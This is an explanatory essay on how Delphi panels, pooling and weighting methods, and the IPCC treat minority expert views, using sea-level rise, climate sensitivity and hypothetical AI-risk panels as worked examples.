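Small panels make this problem worse. If five of the 20 experts in the example had left at random, three or more would have come from the group of six about 13% of the time. A conventional significance test would therefore find no evidence of bias, even though the departures pushed the panel over its threshold. The organisers of a small panel would do better to print both sets of first-round answers.

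Comparing the average scores of leavers and stayers can also miss a loss of minority views. If equal numbers of people leave from the two ends of the scale, the averages may be the same even though the spread falls. *Development of a core outcome set for congenital pulmonary airway malformations*, a study protocol, plans to test after every round, and within each group of participants, whether leavers' scores tend to be higher or lower than stayers'. Most studies do less, but this test could still miss departures from both ends. Comparing how far leavers' and stayers' answers were from the panel's median would detect them.

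Organisers cause some of the attrition themselves. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 Delphi studies. Among those whose panels did not grow, the last round was on average 19% smaller than the first. Organisers often invited only those who had completed the previous round, so an expert who missed one round could not return. In *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, Boel, Navarro-Compan and colleagues (2021) got a 61% response rate when they invited everyone to every round, compared with 46% when they invited only previous respondents, though the final outcome was comparable.

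Another remedy, mentioned by Sinha and his co-authors, is to name in the publication only those participants who completed the process or agreed to the final statement. Crediting people for agreement might keep a dissenter on the panel, but it also gives her a reason to sign something she doesn't believe.

### Which rule counts as consensus

Most organisers define consensus as percentage agreement, the share of the panel whose answers fall in a chosen part of the scale, such as 4 or 5 out of 5. Schifano and Niederberger found this definition in 81% of the studies they reviewed. The cut-offs for consensus ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. Under one set of labels they mention, 70% agreement is "high" consensus, but under another it is only majority agreement. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, a review of earlier reviews, reports cut-offs as low as 20%.

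Precedent seems to matter more than argument in the choice of a consensus threshold. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a protocol for a Norwegian study of nursing staff, uses 80% because it is the strictest of the thresholds common in earlier health studies (70%, 75% and 80%).

Other organisers use the interquartile range, and often declare consensus when it is 1 or less on a five-point scale. *Q sample construction* found that several researchers had justified this threshold by citing two earlier studies, but those studies had used the interquartile deviation, which is half the interquartile range. The popular rule is therefore twice as strict as the one in those studies, apparently by accident.

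The percentage rule and the interquartile rule can produce opposite results from the same answers. Suppose three panels of 20 experts use a nine-point scale to rate how much priority a risk deserves. The last column adds the limit on opposition used in the protocol on lung malformations.

| Answers | At least 70% give 7–9 | Interquartile range of 1 or less | At least 70% give 7–9 and under 15% give 1–3 |
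|---|---|---|---|
| 16 give 8, four give 1 | Pass (80%) | Pass (0) | Fail (20% give 1–3) |
| 14 give 8, six give 2 | Pass (70%) | Fail (6) | Fail (30% give 1–3) |
| Ten give 6, ten give 7 | Fail (50%) | Pass (1) | Fail (50% give 7–9) |

The experts who gave 6 and 7 nearly agree, but they fail two of the three rules. The panel with four ratings of 1 has peaks at opposite ends of the scale, yet passes both of the common rules. The interquartile range stays at zero because it excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. The limit on opposition protects dissenters much better, but a lone opponent on a panel of ten is only 10% of the panel and can't stop the others from declaring consensus.

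An organiser who picked the rule after seeing the answers could find consensus or no consensus in any of these panels. Only 36% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review reported setting their definition of consensus in advance, and 61% didn't report when they set it. The length of the rating scale also affects the result. The review describes an experiment that applied a 75% cut-off to scales of three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the number of points counted as agreement differed between scales.

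A different criterion is stability, which means that answers have stopped changing from one round to the next, however far apart they are. A panel that splits ten to ten twice in a row is stable. This seems the best stopping rule for preserving dissent, because the organisers can stop and report the split. Only 9% of the reviewed studies used this rule.

A table in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* shows that 50% of a panel strongly agreed with one statement in the first round, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. An organiser who required 70% strong agreement would have declared consensus after the second round and had to withdraw it after the third, although the answers had hardly changed. In many studies nobody would have seen the drop, because organisers often remove a statement from the questionnaire once it reaches the threshold.

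Drop-out also lowers the number of supporters needed to meet a percentage threshold. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* used a 70% threshold on a panel that shrank from 16 to 11 between the first two rounds, so a statement needed 12 supporters in the first round but only eight in the second. The organisers excluded statements that fell short, except clinically important ones, which they discussed and reworded for another round.

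An excluded statement may be the most useful one in the study for a reader who wants to know where experts disagree. Nasa and colleagues say that items that repeatedly fail to reach consensus are signs of real disagreement, and that researchers should report them as rigorously as those that pass.

### What a consensus index measures

The simulation by Birko and colleagues also helps show how meaningful consensus figures are. Its artificial experts start with random ratings and move towards the nearest cluster of answers. Birko and colleagues ran three-round Delphis and calculated nine measures of consensus. They varied the number of questions (6 to 40), the number of experts (6 to 50) and conformity (from 0, where nobody moves, to 1, where everyone moves all the way), changing one at a time and running each setting 1,000 times. For each measure, they report the gap between its highest and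 lowest typical values.

| Measure of consensus | Effect of number of questions | Effect of number of experts | Effect of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.504 |
| Share giving the most popular rating | 0.004 | 0.116 | 0.429 |
| Share in the most popular cluster of ratings | 0.008 | 0.130 | 0.200 |
| Interquartile range, as a fraction of the scale | 0.000 | 0.396 | 0.083 |

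Conformity strongly affects most of the measures, while the number of questions has little effect. One measure, the share in the most popular cluster, is close to what organisers calculate when they count adjacent points on a scale as agreement. Conformity alone could change this share by 20 percentage points, enough to turn 60% agreement into 80%.

The interquartile range has the opposite weakness. Conformity barely affects it, probably because the artificial experts gather in separate clusters that can stay far apart. But changing the number of experts shifts it by 0.396 of the scale, or about 3.6 points out of a possible nine, so the same cut-off may represent different levels of agreement on panels of six and 50.

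These are differences between extreme cases, and no real panel consists entirely of people who never change their answers or entirely of people who always copy their neighbours. The artificial experts also had no arguments to share with each other.

### Two camps, one number

Many studies of risk skip the threshold and publish an average. Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities into one by a formula. The linear pool is a weighted mean, with weights *w* that add up to 1:

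p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the odds, where an expert's odds are o = p / (1 − p):

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and then p = o / (1 + o)

Suppose half of a panel puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half at 20%, and all experts are weighted equally. The linear pool averages the probabilities, which gives (0.1% + 20%) / 2 = 10.05%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, 1/999 and 1/4, which is about 0.0158, or a probability of 1.56%. The first result is more than six times the second, and neither matches the estimate of any expert on the panel.

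Both formulas are reasonable. If you think each camp is equally likely to be right, your probability should be 10.05%, as the linear pool gives. But the linear pool changes little when small estimates become even smaller. If the sceptics lowered their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%, the linear pool would fall only to 10.0005%, while the logarithmic pool would fall about tenfold, to 0.16%.

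The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose everyone learns of a test result that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 20. The logarithmic pool rises to 24% in either order, while the linear pool rises to 43% if the experts update first and 69% if the analyst pools first. But a single answer of 0% makes the whole logarithmic pool 0%. Some of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave that answer, so an analyst would have to alter their responses before using the logarithmic pool.

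Taking the median does not solve the problem for a divided panel. If 21 experts split 11 to ten between 0.1% and 20%, the median is whichever figure the 11 gave, and one of them can switch it by changing sides. Rowe and Wright suggest a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme values. On the earlier panel, where nine experts said 2% and one with unpublished test results said 29%, trimming one answer from each end would remove the 29% and with it the only independent evidence.

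### Why average at all?

The best reason for averaging is that, as Rowe and Wright report, the pooled judgments of people who never interact are generally more accurate than individual judgments. The squared error of a panel's mean is also never larger than the average squared error of its members, which follows from the formula in the Zurich experiment on social influence.

In the divided panel example, the mean has a lower squared error than the experts do on average, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, the mean's squared error is 0.010 if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and the experts' average is 0.020. If it does happen, the figures are 0.809 and 0.819. One of the two camps is always more accurate than the mean, but a reader who has no idea which camp that will be is better off with the mean than with an expert picked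 at random.

That is a good reason for a government to use a pooled estimate when it needs a single number, but not to publish only that number, because anyone who later finds evidence for one camp will need to know that there were two. A pooled estimate also can't fall outside the range of the experts' answers, even though separate findings from different experts can together justify a more extreme answer.

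### Weighting experts by their scores

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the best-known version of performance weighting. Each expert answers the test questions with ranges. If she gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 should contain the true value. The analyst scores her on calibration, meaning how closely her ranges match such expected frequencies, and on how narrow the ranges are. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration is too poor. Climate researchers have used the method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

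Suppose the expert with the unpublished test results scores well enough on the performance test to get a weight of 0.6, while the other nine share the remaining 0.4. The linear pool is then 0.6 × 29% + 0.4 × 2% = 18.2%, compared with 4.7% under equal weights. But if her calibration falls below the cut-off, the pool is 2% and her evidence has no effect on it. Performance weighting favours dissenters who do well on the performance test, and they may not be the ones with the evidence.

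Cooke and others have compared weighted with unweighted combinations across dozens of professional studies, and the weighted ones have mostly done better on the test questions. Scoring a method on the same questions that set its weights overstates its accuracy. The advantage shrinks but tends to remain when analysts hold some questions back for testing. Nobody has been able to check whether weighting also improves forecasts of AI catastrophes.

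### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method that needs no test questions. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large, famous city in the state. The minority who said no probably knew the capital is Harrisburg.

The researchers also asked everyone to predict how others would answer. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, "no" got more votes than the group had predicted. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people expect, which here is "no", the correct answer.

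Suppose 90% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were, and 60% would say so if it were not. The majority says yes either way, so a majority vote can't show which is true. People who are unsure of the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If the actual figure is 60%, it is lower than they predicted, which is a sign that Philadelphia is not the capital.

Asking people how sure they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions. On both, two-thirds of ideally rational people answer yes with 2/3 confidence and one-third answer no with 5/6 confidence, but the correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other. No formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right, so a Delphi organiser who circulates only these can't tell an informed minority from a mistaken one.

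Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where the researchers measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors than a majority vote. Among dermatologists judging skin lesions, the improvement was not statistically significant. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* attributes this to the dermatologists all being experts, and so differing less in what they knew. If that is right, the method may also help less with other panels of specialists.

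The average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that a $100,000 artwork was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the professionals got it right only 10% of the time. Each of them knew that expensive art is rare, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. The same problem could affect votes on AI risk, where experts' shared belief that catastrophes are rare could lead a majority to reject good evidence of danger.

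An organiser using this method might ask the panel of ten whether the probability of catastrophe is above 10% on current evidence. Nine experts say no and expect 2% of the panel to say yes. The tenth says yes but expects only 10% to say yes, because she knows her test results are unpublished. The average prediction is 2.8% and the actual share is 10%, so the method selects her answer. If she had instead misread the question and expected 90% to say yes, the average prediction would be 10.8%, above the actual share, and the method would select the majority's answer.

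The result is impressive because the method never examines her evidence, but it is fragile. Prelec and colleagues prove their theorem for ideal respondents, and a panel of ten is very small. If experts already know how their field divides, as many who study AI risk probably do, they will predict the votes accurately and no answer will be surprisingly popular. People can also cheat by predicting a low vote for the answer they favour, though the researchers describe a scoring rule that rewards honesty.

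Prelec and colleagues could show that the method worked only because all 490 of their questions had known answers, though they consider it an advantage that the method can answer questions when nobody can verify the result. On an AI panel, a contrarian who has no evidence and knows that nobody agrees with him would also predict 10% and overrule the other nine.

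## How the IPCC treats minority views

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has drafted reports by consensus since the late 1980s, and it publishes the drafts, reviewers' comments and authors' replies. This makes it a well-documented case of what happens to dissent when a panel has to agree on a text. Several AI assessments have taken it as a model.

The IPCC's members are governments, and it does no research of its own. For each assessment, several hundred scientists volunteer as lead authors. They work in three groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of climate change and ways of limiting it. Each group reviews the published research in a report that can run to thousands of pages. Most readers rely instead on the Summary for Policymakers, a much shorter document that governments go through line by line.

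### What authors and governments must do with dissent

On paper, the IPCC's rules protect minority scientific views well. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, lead authors should identify disparate views with significant scientific or technical support, along with the arguments for them. They must also record valid views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view". A Delphi organiser who drops every statement with less than 70% agreement has no similar duty to report minority views.

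The rules' weak point is the word "valid", because the lead authors decide whether a dissenting view is valid, and most of them will usually hold the view it contradicts. This is hard to avoid, since a report that recorded every opinion would be useless, but it means the rules work best for minorities who are already respectable.

If the expert whose unpublished safety test led her to put the probability of a catastrophe at 29% were on an IPCC author team, she couldn't just tell her colleagues what the test had found, because the procedures don't accept personal communications of results as a source. She would have to hand over a copy of the results that reviewers could ask to see, and the team would have to justify using it. If the results held up, the team would have to describe what they implied, even if nine out of ten members disagreed. This seems a sensible compromise, because it keeps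 out rumours and puts the evidence in front of the majority. But a company that refused to release its test results could keep them out of the report.

Dissenters outside the author team can object during the review. Experts comment on the first draft, and governments and experts on the second. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who can't be authors or reviewers of the same chapter. They check that the authors have considered every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. If significant scientific differences remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them. Once the report is final, the IPCC puts the drafts, comments and replies on its website. Readers can then find out who objected to a sentence and how the authors replied, which almost no Delphi study allows, though they may have to search through tens of thousands of comments on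 a single report.

Under the IPCC (2013) principles, governments must do their best to reach consensus when they approve a report. If they can't, the report must explain the differing views and, on request, record them. The procedures don't give individual authors a comparable right to a signed statement of disagreement.

Two footnotes in the 2007 summary on limiting climate change, both quoted in *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), show how much such records can vary. In one, Austria "could not agree with" the statement that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030 at carbon prices of up to $50 a tonne. In the other, Tuvalu objects to the phrase "low costs" in a passage about forests, and cites a page of the full report stating that costs rise significantly once the value of the land in other uses is counted. Tuvalu's footnote is much more useful to someone trying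 to work out whether the dissenter is right, because, unlike Austria's, it includes the reason for the objection and a place to check it.

Other reservations aren't really about climate science. Saudi Arabia objected to the 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming because it discussed countries' emission pledges, which the Saudi delegation said the Panel had agreed to leave out. The United States declared that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

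According to Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, governments rarely use their right to a formal minority report. The foreword to the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate", but that sentence doesn't describe the opinions.

Line-by-line approval also lets governments weaken statements that most scientists support. The anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly, in a chapter of *Processes* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), describes the session that approved the Sixth Assessment's summary on physical science in the summer of 2021. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate. The authors said the sentence was a statement of fact, and the delegates kept the idea but applied it to the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". Germany, by contrast,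 argued that statements of fact needed no uncertainty labels. O'Reilly thinks some delegates use the language of uncertainty cynically, to slow the session down. Because the rules let everyone object, they protect obstructive objections as much as well-informed ones.

### What "medium confidence" leaves out

IPCC authors use a standard vocabulary to express uncertainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the version they used in the Fifth and Sixth Assessments. An author team grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It separately grades agreement as low, medium or high. It can then combine the two grades into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high".

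Grading evidence and agreement separately is a good idea. If nine experts agreed after reading the same studies, an IPCC team could report high agreement with limited evidence. If each had relied on a separate finding, the team could report high agreement with robust evidence, because the guidance treats independent lines of evidence as a mark of robustness. A Delphi panel that reports 90% agreement doesn't distinguish between these cases.

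Unfortunately, the distinction disappears again when the team merges the grades. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but the guidance gives no formula and lets teams assign different levels to the same pair of grades. "Medium confidence" could therefore come from very different situations:

| Evidence | Agreement | What might lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | High | A few studies that nobody has challenged |
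| Medium | Medium | A fair number of studies, and some experts who doubt them |
| Robust | Low | Many good studies, and experts who split over what they imply |

A reader who sees only "medium confidence" can tell that the authors had reservations, but not how many experts disagreed, whether they thought the risk was higher or lower than the text suggests, or why. In the chapter, the authors are supposed to give a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence and agreement. The reader can recover the minority view only if that account is clear and detailed.

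The IPCC has a second scale for probabilities. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%. If a rise in sea level is "likely" to fall within some range, there may be up to a one-in-three chance that it falls outside. Readers can't tell from the word how much of that chance lies above the range, which is what anyone building a sea wall most needs to know. In a University of Bristol press release, the risk analyst Willy Aspinall warned that looking only at the "likely" range, as in the Fifth Assessment, may lead people to misjudge the risks.

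The vocabulary also affects which findings reach the summary. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to reserve "low confidence" findings for areas of major concern, so a poorly supported minority view has a better chance of appearing if it addresses a major concern. O'Reilly adds that research that doesn't fit the scales, such as interpretive social science, tends not to count as a "key finding". *Confident, likely, or both* reports critics' complaints that Fifth Assessment authors applied the scales inconsistently.

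Mastrandrea and colleagues warn in the guidance that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down her own assessment before the discussion starts, because otherwise the team may not discuss important views properly and its ranges may be too narrow. This is in effect the first round of a Delphi exercise. But they only suggest this step, and they don't ask the team to publish the individual assessments.

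### The ice that the 2007 range left out

The Fourth Assessment, published in 2007, gave 59 cm as its highest model projection for sea-level rise by the end of the century. That figure excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites were already recording such acceleration in places, but the models of the time couldn't reproduce it. The report mentioned the exclusion, but readers who remembered only the number would have missed it.

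A member of the Dutch delegation tried to get a higher number into the summary. He wrote in his diary for 31 January 2007 that he had asked two of the authors how far the sea could rise by 2100. They did not know what the ice sheets would do, though faster melting might push the rise above a metre. The authors offered a sentence saying they couldn't give an upper limit. He thought this was better than the earlier draft but still unsatisfactory, and he didn't press the point because the text seemed acceptable to every delegation.

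So the published text was a consensus in the IPCC's sense, but it did not record the delegate's dissatisfaction. He could have asked for a footnote, as Austria did that same year, but most people who lose an argument at the end of a long meeting presumably don't ask for one.

Conformity alone does not explain this. The authors left out a number because they had no model that could produce one, and they thought it wrong to print a figure without a probability. The evidence for a larger rise came mostly from the distant past, when sea level had sometimes risen by several metres in a century. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer (2012) later found that the report's organisation had contributed to the problem by giving sea-level modellers the central role and making it harder to include other kinds of evidence. On this account, people with a different view lost influence when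 the IPCC drew up the chapters, well before anyone debated the wording.

Critics at the time blamed consensus. Hulme recounts that the climate scientist James Hansen accused his colleagues of "scientific reticence" about extreme outcomes. Oppenheimer and his co-authors argued in 2007 that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainties more than another consensus. They wanted the IPCC to pay more attention to the unlikely but very damaging outcomes at the ends of the range.

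### Asking the ice-sheet experts one by one

One way to explore the tails is to ask experts individually. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, invited 26 leading specialists to estimate how fast each of the three major ice sheets would be adding to sea level in 2100. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012 without consulting their earlier replies. For each quantity, experts gave a middle estimate and a range they judged 90% likely to contain the true value. The researchers combined the answers using Cooke's performance weighting, based on four test questions, though they would have liked more.

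The weighted answers implied that the ice sheets would be raising sea level by 5.4 mm a year in 2100, with a 5% chance of 17.6 mm or more. To calculate the ice sheets' total contribution, Bamber and Aspinall assumed the rate would rise in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year. That gives an average of (0.9 + 5.4) / 2 = 3.15 mm a year, or about 28 cm over 90 years. Their published median was 29 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. Adding glaciers and the expansion of warming water gave a total sea level rise of 33 to 132 cm.

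The experts had also judged whether the recent loss of ice was part of a long-term trend or just natural variation. In 2010, the average probability they gave to a long-term trend was about 60% with equal weights but 34% with performance weights. By 2012 the performance-weighted figure had risen to 50%, while the equal-weighted one had hardly moved. Whether the panel seemed to favor a long-term trend in 2010 therefore depended on the weighting. Bamber and Aspinall rightly concluded that the experts didn't know whether the loss was part of a long-term trend.

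They were less open about disagreement over the worst case. In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (2015), the Dutch climate scientists de Vries and van de Wal objected that the experts disagreed strongly and that the original paper had left this largely undiscussed. A few experts who gave very high estimates for Antarctica had also received high weights. When de Vries and van de Wal weighted every expert equally, their middle estimate for the 95th percentile was 53 cm instead of 84 cm. They also reported the spread around that estimate, with the middle half of expert opinion running from 38 to 77 cm.

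Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that this method amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles, which can produce strange results. Suppose one expert is sure that the rise will be between 0 and 10 cm, and another is sure that it will be between 90 and 100 cm. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 45 to 55 cm, which both consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities would keep both ranges, with a 50% chance of each. When they tested percentile averaging on 33 expert panels, it failed a standard test of accuracy on 18. They added that they would have gone back to the panel for an explanation if the ice-sheet experts had formed two schools with ranges that didn't overlap, but this had not happened.

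In *Response to commentary* (de Vries and van de Wal, 2016), the critics conceded that "consensus distribution" had been a poor name for their result. But they pointed out that only five of the 13 experts had received more than a negligible weight. If just one had, the paper would essentially have reported that person's opinion as the view of "the experts".

De Vries and van de Wal were right about what the original paper should have shown, while their critics were probably right about the arithmetic. The dispute also challenges the assumption that weighting experts equally is better for minority views. Weighting by test scores let a few experts with high estimates influence the result, though it concealed the disagreement. When all experts were weighted equally, the disagreement was visible, but those same few had little influence on the central estimate.

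The experts' uncertainty then grew. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues questioned 22 experts at two workshops in 2018 and asked them to describe the processes behind their numbers. With 2 °C of warming, the median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 26 cm and the 95th percentile was 81 cm. With 5 °C, the figures were 51 and 178 cm. The range was wider than in the earlier study even at a lower temperature, partly because researchers had since proposed new ways the ice might collapse. A Delphi organiser who treated a narrowing range as progress would have mistaken this change for a setback.

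### A second number for the worst case

The IPCC's ranges rose more slowly. *Public understanding of climate change-related sea-level rise* gives the likely rise by 2100 as 26 to 98 cm in the Fifth Assessment and 29 to 110 cm in a 2019 special report. Both ranges cover several emissions scenarios.

In its Sixth Assessment, in 2021, the IPCC separated the processes that it could model with medium confidence from those that it couldn't. According to *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene*, the first group gave a likely sea-level rise of 32 to 61 cm with low emissions and 55 to 90 cm with fairly high ones. For very high emissions, the IPCC also published a projection that included the second group. Its 83rd percentile was 1.61 m, compared with about 1 m without those processes. In the summary, the IPCC told governments that it could not rule out a rise approaching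 2 m by 2100.

The IPCC uses the term "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" for a physically plausible chain of events to which it assigns no exact probability. In one such storyline, the floating ice shelves that hold back Antarctic glaciers break up early, the ice behind them collapses, and Greenland melts faster than the models predict. The IPCC drew on the 2019 expert elicitation and a disputed model of collapsing ice cliffs for the numbers in this storyline.

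This is close to what the Dutch delegate had wanted 14 years earlier. The worst case is now reported separately from the main range, where a majority can reasonably keep it out. It has its own number, a warning that the authors have little confidence in it, and a list of the processes that would have to occur. If someone later shows that one of these processes won't happen, readers will know which number to lower. The storyline still doesn't show how many experts take the worst case seriously.

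### Climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 1979 an American committee chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC's first three assessments, published through 2001, gave the same range, although climate models had changed greatly.

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998) that the climate sensitivity range had become an anchor. It gave modellers, other climate scientists and policymakers a shared estimate to work with, and scientists reinterpreted the range without changing its figures. If so, someone with evidence for a value outside it had to argue against twenty years of precedent as well as her colleagues' evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues later warned authors that estimates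 can stay anchored to earlier values more than is justified.

But an estimate can also stay the same because it is right. In 2021 the Sixth Assessment gave a best estimate of 3 °C, the middle of Charney's range, and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. If adherence to the old range had suppressed good evidence for a climate sensitivity of 1 °C or 6 °C, two decades of further research should have made that evidence hard to ignore. Anchoring on Charney's range may have made scientists too slow to narrow it, but there is little sign that it was centered on the wrong value.

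The Fifth Assessment is more revealing about disagreement. The Fourth had raised the lower end of the likely range for climate sensitivity to 2 °C and given a best estimate of about 3 °C. In 2013 the Fifth lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5 °C again and gave no best estimate. A footnote in the summary explained that lines of evidence disagreed, as did individual studies. Some calculations based on observed warming pointed to about 2 °C, while the average climate model gave a little over 3 °C.

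The IPCC was honest to admit that it had no best estimate, and the footnote told readers what kind of disagreement prevented one. Still, it could have printed two best estimates, one for each line of evidence. A planner who knows that one method gives 2 °C and another 3 °C can test a policy against both and watch for research that explains the gap. "No best estimate" gives her less information than the IPCC had.

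Researchers later traced much of the gap to an uneven pattern of ocean warming that temporarily held down overall warming. Sensitivity estimates based on the historical record therefore tended to be too low. The scientists who favoured a low sensitivity had real but misleading evidence. Informative dissent that turns out to be wrong often rests on such evidence, and the IPCC was right to let this dissent widen its range in 2013.

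### Does consensus make the IPCC too cautious?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists demand more evidence for alarming claims than for reassuring ones because they value restraint and scepticism. If they are right, a consensus procedure will be harder on dissenters who think the majority underestimates a risk than on those who think the majority overestimates it.

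The 2007 sea-level range fits the thesis well, but it isn't an independent test, since three of the four authors also wrote the study of how that range came about. The elicitations are somewhat better evidence, because people from the same field gave a higher number when nobody asked them to agree on it. In 2012, the experts whom Bamber and Aspinall questioned separately gave a weighted median of 29 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets, assuming about 3.5 °C of warming. A year later, the Fifth Assessment's median for the same source was 19 cm, in a scenario with over 4 °C of warming.

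The comparison is imperfect because the IPCC authors had newer models and the weighting favoured some experts with high estimates. It also doesn't show that the lower estimate was too low, because we won't know for decades how far the sea will rise.

The IPCC's record elsewhere is mixed. In 1990 it projected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions continued unchecked. The world has since warmed by roughly 0.2 °C per decade, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the scenario assumed. The 2007 assessment that left out fast-moving ice also contained a badly sourced claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. As Skea recounts, the IPCC's leaders admitted in 2010 that its authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. This dramatic error appeared deep in a chapter of a 938-page volume, whereas the sea-level range was a headline figure, so perhaps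 IPCC authors are cautious mainly where they expect people to look.

The ice-cliff collapse hypothesis is the best argument for caution. Once a floating ice shelf has gone, the cliff of ice behind it may be too tall to support its own weight. It then collapses and exposes a taller cliff, which also collapses. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model that included this mechanism. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* reports that their average projections for Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 were 64 cm and 105 cm, depending on the sea level they assumed for a warm period about three million years ago. A simpler model without the mechanism gave a 90% range of −1 to 29 cm.

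Later studies cast doubt on the high figures. Tamsin Edwards and colleagues (2019) showed that a model could reproduce past sea-level changes without cliff collapse, and that the projections were much lower when it was left out. Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues (2024) simulated Thwaites Glacier, one of the most vulnerable in Antarctica, and found that this kind of runaway collapse was unlikely there this century, though the glacier would keep retreating for other reasons. If the IPCC had built its main range around the 2016 results, it would probably have had to lower that range within a few years.

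Caution about the main range was partly right, but that doesn't excuse giving governments no figure for the worst case in 2007. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal when they are severe or irreversible, and O'Reilly notes that a levee built for the middle of the range is very different from one built for the top. A coastal engineer could have used even a rough number marked as low-confidence.

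The least-drama thesis therefore plausibly describes how scientists behave in some prominent cases, but the evidence doesn't show that consensus is the cause. A scientist who dislikes drama can understate her estimate even when she works alone, and scientists who have no model of a process will leave it out of their projections whether or not they have to agree on them.

### The case for consensus, and the Seventh Assessment

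Hulme describes the traditional argument for consensus, which holds that people who apply the same rules of reasoning to the same evidence should reach the same conclusion, so a lasting disagreement suggests that they haven't tried hard enough or that some of them are biased. He is unconvinced, and cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified analysts reached quite different conclusions from identical data. He also notes that many of the IPCC's critics share the assumption that experts should agree, which lets them treat a single dissenter as proof that the whole report is unsound.

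A better argument for consensus is that a statement is hard to dismiss when people with different interests have all had the chance to block it. *Aspiring to consensus*, a talk given in Athens in May 2025 by Jim Skea, who has chaired the IPCC since 2023, offers some support for this. Skea quoted the rules on recording disparate views and described how the IPCC's wording on human influence had changed. In 1995 the IPCC said the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate", and by the Sixth Assessment it said it was "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Oil-exporting countries accepted the second statement too, which makes it harder to dismiss than a survey of climate scientists would be. The same argument doesn't work for a range like the one for sea level, where agreement may only mean that people left out whatever they couldn't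 agree on.

Skea's talk also showed how far the IPCC can be from consensus. By then, governments had failed in three successive plenary sessions to agree on a timetable for the Seventh Assessment. In February 2025, they had also failed to agree on the official report of their previous session. Under the IPCC's principles, governments are supposed to record their disagreements about policy and procedure in these session reports, so a dispute over a report can delay the record of those disagreements.

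The IPCC's member governments agreed on the outlines of the three main reports in February 2025, partly by replacing specific terms with vague ones, according to Science|Business' *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action*. A heading that had mentioned a transition from unabated fossil fuels to electrification and clean energy became "Energy transitions". Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, was concerned that some fundamental scientific terms had disappeared or lost prominence. Authors can still write about fossil fuels, but a dissenter whose topic has no heading will have a harder time getting space for it, much as the experts on past sea levels did in 2007.

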